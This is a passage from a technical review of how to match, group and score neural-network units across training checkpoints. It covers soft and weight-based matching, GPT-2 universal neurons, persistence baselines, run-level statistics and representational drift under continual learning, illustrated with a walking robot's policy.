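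Jhunjhunwala and colleagues match successive checkpoints of one run with the Hungarian algorithm because reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes. This means that training could reorder the units, but doesn't show that it did. For checkpoints of a single run, it is more informative to report the mean score with units paired by index, the mean score with units paired by matching, and the share of units that match themselves. An index mean of 0.60 and a matched mean of 0.95 would suggest that many units had exchanged roles. If the matched mean were only 0.62, the old responses would mostly have disappeared from individual units. Some gap is normal, since the matched mean can never be lower than the index mean.

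### Layers of unequal size

One-to-one matching needs two layers with the same number of units. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with soft matching, which lets a unit divide its match among several partners. For layers of N₁ and N₂ units, the score is

max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

where the entries of P are never negative, each row of P adds up to 1/N₁ and each column adds up to 1/N₂. Khosla and Williams compare this to moving goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. With two units on one side and three on the other, each of the two has a half to send and each of the three needs a third. One solution is for each sender to supply one receiver in full and send its remaining sixth to the third receiver.

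When the layers are equal in size, splitting doesn't improve the match. Any split matching is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, so its total correlation can't exceed that of the best pairing. The soft score therefore equals the mean correlation after one-to-one matching. The computation takes on the order of N³ log N steps.

A simpler option, semi-matching, pairs each unit with its most similar unit in the other layer, even if that unit is already paired. This inflates similarity scores for wide layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while layer Z has six units that reproduce all of them. Semi-matching gives a perfect score of 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, although X and Y score 0 with each other. Soft matching scores both comparisons with Z at 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the smaller layer. *Representational Alignment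 Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to match layers as well as units, so that it can compare networks of different depths.

### Matching by weights

A researcher can also match units without any reference states, since two units with the same incoming weights and bias compute the same response. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used this to merge separately trained networks. Averaging two networks' weights makes sense only if their units are in a common order. For a network with the robot's three weight tables, and leaving out the biases, their method looks for the reorderings P₁ and P₂ of network B's hidden layers that maximise

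⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds up the products. With activations, each layer is a separate assignment problem. Here the middle term contains both reorderings, so the layers depend on each other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight tables, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They therefore hold all the reorderings but one fixed, solve the assignment problem for that layer, move on to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes but may miss the best solution.

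They tested the result by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring the barrier, or how far the loss rises along the way. Matching removed the barrier for networks that recognise handwritten digits and for wide networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It lowered the barrier by 67% on the much larger ImageNet, and a barrier remained for narrow networks.

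Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves its role unchanged but changes how strongly its incoming and outgoing weights count in weight matching. Comparing checkpoints by standardised traces avoids this problem. Weight matching also works poorly on partly trained networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, found that it failed to align two image classifiers trained for fewer than about 80 epochs (passes through the training data). They judged activation matching more robust in general. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) still uses weight matching to put networks' units in a common order before training a model to generate new weights.

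Sharma's group also provide indirect evidence that units keep the same roles within a run. They matched two separately initialised classifiers at the end of training, then applied the same pairing to earlier checkpoints of both runs. The barrier in classification error was only 3% to 8% throughout, compared with about 70% between the trained networks without matching. If units had often exchanged roles within either run, the final pairing should have failed at earlier checkpoints. The evidence is weaker for the first checkpoints, because a network barely above chance has little accuracy to lose. Both classifiers trained on a single task, so the result may not hold for a robot whose reward keeps changing.

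Sharma and colleagues matched networks A and B to a third network, C, and then compared A with B. The barrier was much higher than when they matched A and B directly, although it shrank as the networks got wider. Matching units from each checkpoint to the next may likewise produce different pairs than matching the first checkpoint directly to the last. Doing both shows which units the chain of matches has tracked consistently. *Model Merging* (2026) treats matching several networks at once as a separate problem.

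### Reordering, rotation and linear maps

If separately trained networks learned the same units in a different order, reordering would align them as well as any other transformation. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on pairs of convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They treated each channel (one filter applied across the whole image) as a unit and recorded its value at the centre of the image. For each layer, they fitted one network's activations to the other's by reordering the units, by a rotation or reflection, and by any linear map. They scored each fit by the cross-validated correlation between the fitted and actual activations.

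Rotation scored almost as well as an unrestricted linear map, while reordering the units scored lower. A rotation therefore captures most of the agreement that a linear map can find, and matching single units captures a smaller part. All three scores fell with depth.

To check whether the reordering scores reflected shared units, the researchers applied a random rotation to one network's activations and matched the units again. The lowest and highest scores among each network's layers were:

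| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the scores, so the networks share some of their axes. But one ResNet50 layer still scored 0.74 after rotation made its axes arbitrary, so a matched correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence of shared units unless it drops after rotation. For ResNet18, Kapoor and colleagues report differences of 10% to 202%, which make sense only as percentages of the rotated score. In the most affected layer, the original units therefore scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, one ResNet50 layer scored slightly higher after rotation.

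Rotation made no detectable difference in vision transformers, so there was no sign of shared axes. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU may explain the contrast with the convolutional networks. ReLU activations can't be negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep all non-negative activations non-negative are those that just reorder the units. The transformers use an activation function that allows negative values. The walking robot's hidden layers use ReLU, so the convolutional networks are the closer comparison, although the study includes no control policies.

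The researchers used only the rotation score to measure changes over training. Most of the agreement between two image classifiers appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Between Pythia language models, agreement peaked at around 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept improving at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens. The researchers also used the rotation score to test image classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Agreement in the early layers was about as high as on ordinary images, but it was lower in the later layers.

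The rotation score doesn't depend on which units carry a response, so these results can't show when individual units began to match between runs, or whether matched pairs stay matched on unfamiliar inputs. Two runs could also agree early while the units in each keep changing, if both networks change in similar ways.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed individual neurons across seeds and checkpoints. They took five copies of the GPT-2 Small language model, trained from different seeds, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training), and recorded activations over 5 million tokens of text.

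For each neuron in a reference model, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with any neuron in a randomly rotated version of that other model's layer. They counted a neuron as universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 qualifies if its rotated baseline is 0.2, but not if it is 0.4. Subtracting the baseline corrects for the high scores that Kapoor's group found with arbitrary axes.

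The definition is looser than the word "universal" suggests. It compares the reference model with one other model at a time, so a neuron doesn't have to recur in all five models. It also allows several neurons to share the same partner (semi-matching).

| Checkpoint | Neurons with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
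| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

About 95% of the neurons had no counterpart by the 0.5 standard. But over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with a base rate of about 6%. This persistence rate was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers. It was lowest in the middle layers, roughly the third to the sixth, and higher near the input.

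Nandan and colleagues identify a neuron by its index from one checkpoint to the next, so their result shows that the index is informative within a run. However, it measures only whether a neuron stays universal. A neuron could match one partner at 100,000 steps, change its response, match a different partner at 200,000, and still count as persistent. Conversely, a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost, although almost nothing has changed. Correlating each neuron's trace at one checkpoint with its trace at a later one would measure persistence directly.

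The researchers also set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Doing the same to all the other neurons had little effect, even though they make up about 94% of the total.

### Units that are hard to match

A dead unit has no standardised trace, so it can't be matched. If ten units die between two checkpoints, leaving them out removes ten of the largest changes from the average. It also leaves the two layers with different numbers of units, so the researcher must either use soft matching or leave some units unmatched. Reporting how many units were dead at only one checkpoint keeps these changes visible.

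Near-duplicate units make the pairing unreliable. In the four-unit layer, swapping the partners of units 1 and 2 would lower the total by only 0.10, while swapping those of units 3 and 4 would lower it by 2. Sampling noise could easily reverse the pairing of units 1 and 2. If two units were exact duplicates, both pairings would tie and the algorithm would pick one arbitrarily. Matching on two separate sets of reference states shows which pairs are dependable. Duplicates can also make their region look better matched than it is, because a wrong match between them still scores highly.

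A sign flip occurs when a unit's later trace is the negative of its earlier one, giving a cosine of −1. Matching on the signed cosine treats this as the worst possible pair, while matching on the absolute cosine treats it as perfect. The right choice depends on the activation function. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. With ReLU, the same reversal generally changes the behaviour, so a flipped trace is a real change. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues match units on the signed cosine but group units within a layer on the absolute cosine. A unit that flipped could therefore stay in the same group but no longer be matched to its earlier trace.

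Some units have no close match in the other network. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters to represent faces while another uses five. One-to-one matching must then pair the sixth filter with something almost unrelated. In their classifiers, the share of units without a match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

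When a unit has no single match in the other network, a combination of units there may still reproduce its response. Li's group could predict a first-layer unit fairly well from a weighted sum of about five units in the other network, and a second-layer unit from two or three. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) suggests a related cause of missing matches, that two networks in superposition may arrange the same features differently across their neurons.

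To avoid forcing dissimilar units into pairs, a researcher can let any unit stay unmatched and add a fixed amount to the total similarity score for each one that does. If that amount is 0.15, the best matching never includes a pair with a similarity below 0.3, because leaving both units unmatched would score higher. The researcher can then report the number of unmatched units separately from the average similarity of the matched pairs, so that the loss of a few units doesn't look like a slight change in all of them.

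## Grouping units into regions and scoring how well they persist

Matching tracks units one at a time, but units that respond together may also stay together or separate. To study this, a researcher divides the layer into regions, then scores how well the units in each region keep their responses and keep responding together with the same units.

### Linking units that respond alike

Grouping starts from the co-activation matrix R, whose entry Rᵢⱼ is the cosine between the standardised traces of units i and j in the same layer at the same checkpoint.

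The simplest grouping, which Jhunjhunwala and colleagues use, links every pair of units whose absolute cosine |Rᵢⱼ| is at least a threshold τ. Two units belong to the same region if a path of links connects them. In the four-unit layer of the previous section, units 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.95, units 2 and 3 have a cosine of 0.32, and every other pair has a cosine of 0. A threshold of 0.70 puts units 1 and 2 in one region and leaves units 3 and 4 on their own. A threshold of 0.30 would add unit 3 to the region, even though its cosine with unit 1 is 0.

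*Stars* (2022), a paper on clustering very large datasets, explains that this grouping method is a form of single-linkage clustering. Its known weakness is chaining, in which one intermediate unit joins two dissimilar groups. Suppose 40 units follow the robot's forward speed and 40 follow its upward speed, and the two speeds are uncorrelated over the reference states. One more unit follows the sum of the two standardised speeds, so its cosine with each of the other 80 is 0.71. At a threshold of 0.70, all 81 units form one region. At 0.72, they form two regions of 40, with one unit left over. If the intermediate unit became inactive before the next checkpoint, the 81-unit region would split into two regions of 40, even though the other 80 units had not changed.

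According to *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (2012), practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage to avoid chaining. Average linkage compares two groups by the mean similarity of all pairs between them, and complete linkage by their least similar pair. Neither would join the two speed groups, because units in one have a cosine of 0 with units in the other. Single linkage is more stable, since small changes in similarity only slightly change the level at which groups merge. With one fixed threshold, however, a small change can still push a link across it and merge or split whole regions.

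Taking absolute values also puts units that oppose each other in the same region. A unit that is active when the left legs swing forward and one that is active when the right legs do may have a cosine close to −1. Grouping them makes sense if the researcher wants everything involved in the stride, but not if a region should contain only units that are active together. *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?* (Langfelder, Luo and colleagues, 2011) discusses the same choice for groups of genes, noting that geneticists have successfully used both signed and unsigned networks and that the right choice depends on the application.

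The threshold largely determines how big the regions are, and no single value suits every network. The robot study used values from 0.55 to 0.90 across its robots. In a layer of 150 units, 150 links placed at random would join about 120 of them into one region, although the links make up only 1.3% of the possible pairs. Real co-activation links tend to fall within tight groups and so join fewer units, but a small change in the threshold can still greatly change the size of the largest region.

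A region may therefore seem to disappear between checkpoints just because one cosine fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Langfelder and colleagues use "weak non-preservation" for a group that can't be found with the current settings, and "strong non-preservation" for one that no settings would find. One way to avoid confusing the two is to define a region at one checkpoint and score the matched units at the other without regrouping them.

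### Clustering without a threshold

Spectral clustering uses the strengths of all the links. Li and colleagues built one table W of the correlations between units, both within and across two networks, and computed the Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums. If W consists of groups with only weak links between them, the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are nearly constant within each group, so k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, can separate the groups. Because the table covers both networks, one cluster can include units from each without any one-to-one matching. The researcher must still choose the number of clusters and decide how to treat negative correlations.

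Modularity clustering chooses the number of groups itself. Let A be the table of absolute similarities, with the diagonal set to zero and the other entries scaled to add up to 1, and let kᵢ be the sum of row i. The modularity score is

Q = Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ),

where the sum runs over all i and j in the same group. The product kᵢkⱼ is the similarity to expect if each unit spread its links at random. Putting the whole layer in one group gives Q = 0. For the 81 units that follow the robot's speeds, dividing them into the two speed groups, with the intermediate unit in either one, gives Q = 0.48. Modularity clustering therefore keeps apart the groups that the threshold joined.

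In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) applied this method to 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the modularity score more than any other setting they tried. They had expected it to lower the score by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another. A high modularity score can therefore reflect redundancy instead of a division of labour.

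Lange and colleagues also compared grouping units by how they respond to inputs, such as by co-activation, with grouping them by how they affect the output. Methods of the same kind mostly agreed with one another, but the two kinds produced quite different groups. Units that co-activate in a walking robot's policy may therefore affect the robot's movements in quite different ways.

### Grouping by task

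Another approach groups units by the tasks in which their activations vary. A unit's task variance, TV, is the variance of its activation over the inputs of one task. For two tasks A and B, its fractional task variance is

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B).

A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with a variance of 4 over walking states and 1 over hopping states has an FTV of 0.6. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) used task variance to find eight clusters of units in a recurrent network trained on working-memory tests. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each time step.

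Grouping units by task variance can give different groups from grouping them by co-activation. Two units that vary only during hopping have the same task preference, but their activation traces may be unrelated. A unit can also vary equally during walking and hopping while tracking something different in each.

Whether such groups appear depends partly on the activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, re-examined a 2019 finding that recurrent networks form task-specific groups with some activation functions but not with tanh. They trained networks on 11 tasks and compared two that have little in common. One is to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other is to pick the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared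 with 30% with tanh.

The researchers then disabled the part of the network assigned to each task and scored how much this harmed that task while sparing the other. Higher scores meant the two tasks were more cleanly separated.

| How they divided the layer | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

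The tanh network had separable parts, but they were combinations of units, so finding no regions among a layer's units is not evidence that the layer has no parts. The walking robot's ReLU layers are closer to the softplus case, where groups of units worked fairly well.

### A stable core in the brain

Neuroscientists have also looked for a stable group within a network that is learning. In *Task-Based Core-Periphery Organization of Human Brain Dynamics*, Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues (2013) scanned 20 people four times over about six weeks while they learned sequences of finger movements. They divided the brain into 112 areas and each scan into windows of two to three minutes. In each window they measured how closely the activity of every pair of areas was related, and grouped the areas using a version of modularity that covers all the windows together.

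An area's flexibility is the share of window-to-window steps at which it changes group. Average flexibility ranged from about 4% to 14%. The researchers set a baseline for flexibility by randomly rewiring the links that connect each area to itself in the next window. Nineteen areas, mostly involved in movement and sensation, were less flexible than this baseline and formed the core. Twenty-five were more flexible and formed the periphery, and the other 68 fell in between. *Flexible network community organization*, a later study of memory, also found that networks of primary sensory areas were the most stable.

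The core areas also tended to have the strongest links with one another. Bassett and colleagues see this as a sign that areas needed throughout the task stay active together. But noise may also be less likely to move an area with many strong links into a different group, so the area's stability could partly result from how the method forms groups. In a neural policy, a large region can likewise look persistent because its units are similar.

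### The persistence score

The robot researchers give each matched unit a score that combines its response with its partners. Let zₖ be the standardised trace of unit k at the earlier checkpoint and z′ₖ the trace of its match at the later one. Let rₖ list unit k's co-activation with all the other units in its layer, and let r′ₖ list the same values for its match, with the other units in matched order. The persistence score is

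pₖ = ½ [cos(zₖ, z′ₖ) + cos(rₖ, r′ₖ)].

A region's score is the average over its units. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the second term connectivity similarity, but it compares activations and doesn't use the network's weights.

The second term is needed because a unit can keep the same response while the units it co-activates with change. Suppose a unit has a co-activation of 0.9 with five units and 0 with five others, and these values are swapped by the next checkpoint. If the unit's own trace has not changed, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

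A region can also stay together while its response changes completely. For example, twenty units that followed forward speed might all switch to following upward speed. If the two speeds are uncorrelated and no other unit follows either of them, the first term is 0 but the second is close to 1. The region's score is about 0.5, the same as for the unit that kept its response and lost its partners, so the two terms are worth reporting separately.

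### When redundancy looks like persistence

Units in a tight region resemble one another, so even a wrong pairing inside the region scores high on both terms. Suppose the four-unit layer has not changed, but the researcher pairs unit 1 with unit 2 and unit 2 with unit 1. Their traces have a cosine of 0.95, and so do their rows of co-activation, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.95.

Making the same mistake with units 3 and 4 gives a trace cosine of 0. Unit 4 has no co-activation with any other unit, so its row is all zeros and the second term is best counted as 0 too. The wrong pairing therefore lowers the near-duplicates' score by 0.05, but it lowers the score for units 3 and 4 to 0.

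The definition above leaves each unit's cosine with itself out of the rows. That cosine is always 1, so including it would credit wrongly paired units for a similarity that every unit has. For the wrongly paired units 3 and 4, the second term would then be 0.95 and the overall score 0.48.

Suppose a layer has 150 units, of which 80 form a region with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, and the other 70 are unrelated to anything. Pairing the 80 units at random with one another gives about 0.90 on the first term and almost 1 on the second, for a score of 0.95. Pairing the other 70 at random gives a score near 0. If the matched scores are 0.97 for the region and 0.80 for the rest, the region has the higher score, but that score is only 40% of the way from its random score to 1, compared with 80% for the other units.

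The region's high score reflects real persistence in the response that its 80 units share. However, averaging over units counts that response 80 times, because the units mostly repeat one signal. By a common measure of effective dimension, their activity occupies only about 1.2 dimensions, compared with 70 for the other units.

Region size alone also raises the second term. Suppose a region keeps exactly the same traces, with cosines of 0.9 inside it, while every unit outside it takes on an unrelated new response. With the equivalent of about 100 independent reference states, unrelated units typically have cosines of about ±0.1 by chance. For a region of 80 units in a layer of 150, the second term is about 0.99, because each row contains 79 large entries that haven't changed. For a region of five units, the term is about 0.69, because each row has only four such entries and 145 small ones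 that have changed at random. Both regions are perfectly stable, but their overall scores are 0.99 and 0.85.

### Baselines for a persistence score

The most direct check is to shuffle partners within each region. The researcher pairs each unit with the match of another unit chosen at random from its region, recomputes both terms, and repeats this many times. If the average shuffled score is f and the real score is s, the rescaled score (s − f)/(1 − f) measures how much the units have kept beyond what region membership alone would guarantee. When f is very close to 1, the rescaled score is unreliable, and the researcher can conclude only that the region's common response persisted.

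Langfelder and colleagues simulated this kind of shuffle with ten groups of genes. In five of the groups, they shuffled the gene labels within each group but kept the genes strongly correlated with one another. Measures of average link strength reliably distinguished these groups from ones that had broken up. A measure that compared the pattern of correlations gene by gene could not, because the shuffle had destroyed that pattern.

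Comparing a region with random groups tests whether it persists better than an arbitrary set of units. Langfelder and colleagues randomly reassign the group labels in the second network, then express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the shuffled average. Based on simulations, they suggest treating scores below 2 as no evidence of preservation and scores above 10 as strong evidence. These scores tend to rise with group size, so they can't fairly compare a region of 80 units with one of five. Geneticists still use such tests. *Embryonic Hormetic Priming Modulates Later‐Life Thermal Tolerance*, for example, used 10,000 random permutations to compare gene groups between two families of animals.

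In a neural policy, the comparison groups for a region need to match its redundancy as well as its size, because 80 units drawn at random from the whole layer will usually be much less alike than 80 units from one region. The largest region may have no such match in its layer, but the researcher can build an artificial one by keeping the signal that the region's units share and replacing the rest of each unit's trace with unrelated variation. Alternatively, the researcher can remove units from the region until no two are close duplicates, then compare those left with an equal number of units from elsewhere in the layer.

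Large regions also have an advantage in matching, because the algorithm can choose each unit's partner from dozens of near-duplicates. Comparing units by index removes this advantage by allowing each unit only one partner. If the index score is almost as high as the matched score, the result does not depend on the choice of partner. Redundancy can still inflate the index score, as it did for units 1 and 2 of the four-unit layer.

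A control run that continues training on one task shows how much the region would have changed without a task switch. The control should receive the same amount of training between checkpoints, which may mean a different number of phases if phases vary in length. Its regions should also be similar in size and redundancy. If its largest region is much smaller, as in the robot study's single-task runs, its score may be lower for that reason and not because its response is less stable. Comparing the rescaled scores reduces this problem.

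Matching a region in one run with the most similar region in a run from an independent seed measures how much agreement comes from the shared inputs, architecture and tasks, and from any redundancy in the regions. A score within one run is evidence that the network has retained something from its own past only if it is higher than this between-run score.

### Counting runs instead of transitions

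A transition is a change from one phase to the next. A long run can contain dozens of transitions, but they are not independent samples. They all share the same starting weights, and a large region that forms early can appear in every later comparison. Neighbouring transitions also share a checkpoint. For example, the turning checkpoint ends the transition from walking and starts the transition to hopping.

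If there are n runs with m transitions each, and ρ is the correlation between transitions in the same run, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent transitions:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten runs with 90 transitions each supply 900 scores. These are equivalent to about 91 independent scores if ρ = 0.1, and about 20 if ρ = 0.5. Longer runs would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed n/ρ. The robot study tested 916 transitions from ten runs as if they were independent, although according to its supplement they are not fully so.

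A safer test first averages the gap between the large region and the rest of the layer within each run, which leaves one number per run. With ten runs, a t-test on those averages has nine degrees of freedom. An even simpler test counts how many of the averages are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, the probability that all ten would be positive is 1 in 1,024.

To compare ten multi-task runs with eight single-task runs, the researcher can shuffle the labels of the 18 run averages. There are 43,758 ways to divide the averages into groups of ten and eight, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00002. To keep the individual transitions, the researcher can instead use a bootstrap that draws whole runs first and then transitions within them.

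These tests show whether a gap recurs across runs, but not why. If redundancy raises the large region's score in every run, more runs will only make the inflated gap look more certain. The averages should therefore use scores already rescaled against the shuffle within each region.

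## Representational drift, or changing units behind unchanged behaviour

A unit can lose its old response while the network keeps performing the same task just as well. Neuroscientists first noticed such changes in living brains and named them representational drift. Because of drift, a low persistence score after a change of reward doesn't show that the new reward caused the units to change.

### What counts as drift

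*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in a network's internal responses to the same inputs while its performance on the task stays the same. The change must be cumulative, so that the responses move further and further from where they started. If performance improves or worsens, the change is learning or forgetting. If the responses only fluctuate around a fixed average, the change is noise, which in a brain can come from shifts in attention or from randomness in how neurons release chemical signals.

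Comparing checkpoints at several distances separates cumulative change from noise. Suppose a unit's trace correlates at 0.90 with its trace one checkpoint later. After ten checkpoints, the correlation will still be about 0.90 if the unit only fluctuates around a fixed response, but it will fall to about 0.35 (0.90¹⁰) if every interval adds a new, unrelated change of the same size.

By this definition, most of the change in activations between a robot's walking and hopping checkpoints isn't drift, because the same state now calls for different motor commands. To look for drift, a researcher would compare the walking checkpoint of one cycle with the walking checkpoint of the next, provided the robot walks equally well at both. Equal reward is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, since two different gaits can earn the same reward, so the researcher would also compare the motor commands on the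 reference states. Performance must also be tested in a broad enough range of conditions. The robot-arm model Pi0 kept almost all of its performance on familiar scenes but failed on altered ones, so it would be wrong to call all of its internal change drift.

### Recordings from animals

The first evidence came from experiments that recorded the same neurons for weeks. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) recounts how Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-maze almost perfectly. The neurons gradually changed which places in the maze they preferred, and decoders trained on one day's activity did worse on more distant days. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) describes one way the mice could keep performing well: the activity could change in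 directions that carry no information about the task. Drift is common but not universal. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that it is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in sensory and motor areas, and that bats flying fixed routes show exceptionally stable responses. Some apparent drift may come from changes in how an animal samples a stimulus, which fixed reference states rule out in a neural policy.

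### Why a network keeps changing after it has learned

Drift is possible because many weight settings compute the same function. In a linear network, for example, the hidden activations can rotate by any angle without changing the output if the next layer's weights rotate to compensate. A 90-degree rotation can make two units exchange their responses, with one of them changing sign.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) explains how ordinary training moves a two-layer network from one equivalent setting to another. The network learns from one random example at a time, with a small penalty on large weights. Drift then arises in four steps.

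1. The network reaches a setting with the lowest possible average loss. Every rotation of its hidden layer is equally good.
2. Training continues. A single example's gradient usually differs from the average gradient, so each update moves the weights slightly.
3. If a movement raises the average loss, later updates pull the weights back. These movements stay small.
4. If a movement leads to an equally good setting, nothing pulls the weights back. These movements add up to a random walk, and the hidden responses slowly rotate.

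In this network, an update moves the weights along the set of equivalent settings only when the weights are already slightly off that set. The variance of that displacement is proportional to the learning rate η, and the squared size of an update for a given displacement is proportional to η², so the rate of diffusion is proportional to η³. Halving the learning rate would cut the rate of diffusion per update to an eighth. The theory also predicts slower drift in the responses to inputs the network sees often.

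Inputs that the network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, analysed four linear networks, three of which learn to represent the directions in which their inputs vary most and to suppress the others. In the simplest of them, once learning is complete, an input causes an update only when it has components in both the represented and the suppressed directions. Responses to relevant inputs drift faster when inputs vary more along the suppressed directions and when there are more of those directions. A walking robot's policy is not linear, but the result suggests that sensor readings irrelevant to the current reward could still change how units respond to the readings that matter.

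These theories probably oversimplify drift by treating it as an undirected random walk. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift measured in two areas of the cortex does not fit a Gaussian random walk. Drift can also have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a small ReLU network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. They kept training it, with random noise added to the updates, long after its performance had levelled off.

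The network went through three overlapping phases. It first learned the task. Then, over a much longer period, fewer and fewer units stayed active, and the remaining ones became more specific to one position. Finally, the number of active units levelled off, but their individual responses kept changing. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no change after the initial learning, whereas the optimiser Adam produced the slow loss of active units even without added noise. An increase in dead units between two checkpoints may therefore be unrelated to a new task.

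### Weight changes that the reference states miss

Some weight changes don't affect the activations. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, distinguish three kinds of freedom in a network that must keep the same outputs. A unit's incoming weights can change without changing the total input it receives in any of the tested conditions. That input can change without changing the unit's activation, for instance if it stays below zero in a ReLU unit. Finally, the activations can change without changing the output, and only this kind of change appears as drift.

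The other two can still affect the response to a state outside the reference set. Suppose a unit is inactive on every walking state, with inputs between −3 and −2. Further training might raise those inputs to between −0.5 and −0.1. The unit would look unchanged on the walking states, but a stumble that didn't activate it before might now do so.

### New learning in directions the old task ignores

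A second source of drift is learning something new. Suppose the readout for an old task is the sum of the activations in a layer of two units. If the activations for some input are (3, 1), the readout is 4. New learning changes them to (5, 1). That change of (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which raises the readout by 2, and (1, −1), which leaves it unchanged. If the new learning had made only the second change, the activations would have become (4, 0) and the readout would still have been 4.

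Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, apply this split to whole layers. Let Δh be the change in a layer's response to an old input, written as a row. Let the columns of C be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the old readout W_R uses (its range), and let the columns of N span the remaining directions (its null space). Then

Δh = Δh CCᵀ + Δh NNᵀ, with NNᵀW_Rᵀ = 0.

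The second part can be any size without affecting the old task. The researchers tested this on a linear network with 11 hidden units, which learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. When they confined changes from the second task to the null space, the network performed the first task about as well as one with frozen hidden weights, and learned the second as well as an unrestricted network.

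This method needs each task to have its own readout, which stays fixed after the task ends. The walking robot has a single output layer that serves every task and keeps learning, so the activation directions that don't affect walking can change. In nonlinear networks with several layers, researchers can only estimate which directions matter. In a deeper image network, Anthes and colleagues had to re-estimate them repeatedly during training.

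Networks can also drift in directions that the old task uses. When a network replays stored examples while learning something new, interference with an old task raises the loss on those examples, and further updates lower it again. Those updates need not restore the old activations, because later layers can adjust to the new ones. In an image classifier that learned eleven tasks, Anthes and colleagues found that replay kept the first task's accuracy high while responses to its images moved in both the range and the null space. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, restricted movement in both.

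### Four learning rules and one set of images

Van der Veldt's group therefore expected replay to allow drift and EWC to suppress it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested that prediction with fixed reference states. Their first network, an image classifier called ResNet-18, learned 100 classes of photograph in 20 successive tasks of five classes each. After every task, they ran it on the same held-out images from the first task. They trained ten networks under each of four rules:

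- Naive training used only the current task.
- EWC penalised changes to important weights.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) kept a copy of the network from before each new task and penalised differences between the old and new outputs on the new images.
- Replay mixed in 300 stored images per earlier class.

Naive training quickly lost the earlier tasks, so its internal changes count as forgetting. The network trained with replay retained them best and still learned new ones, yet its responses to the first task's images grew steadily less similar as the number of intervening tasks increased. LwF was intermediate in both retention and drift. With EWC, the responses hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Later layers drifted faster than earlier ones with both replay and LwF.

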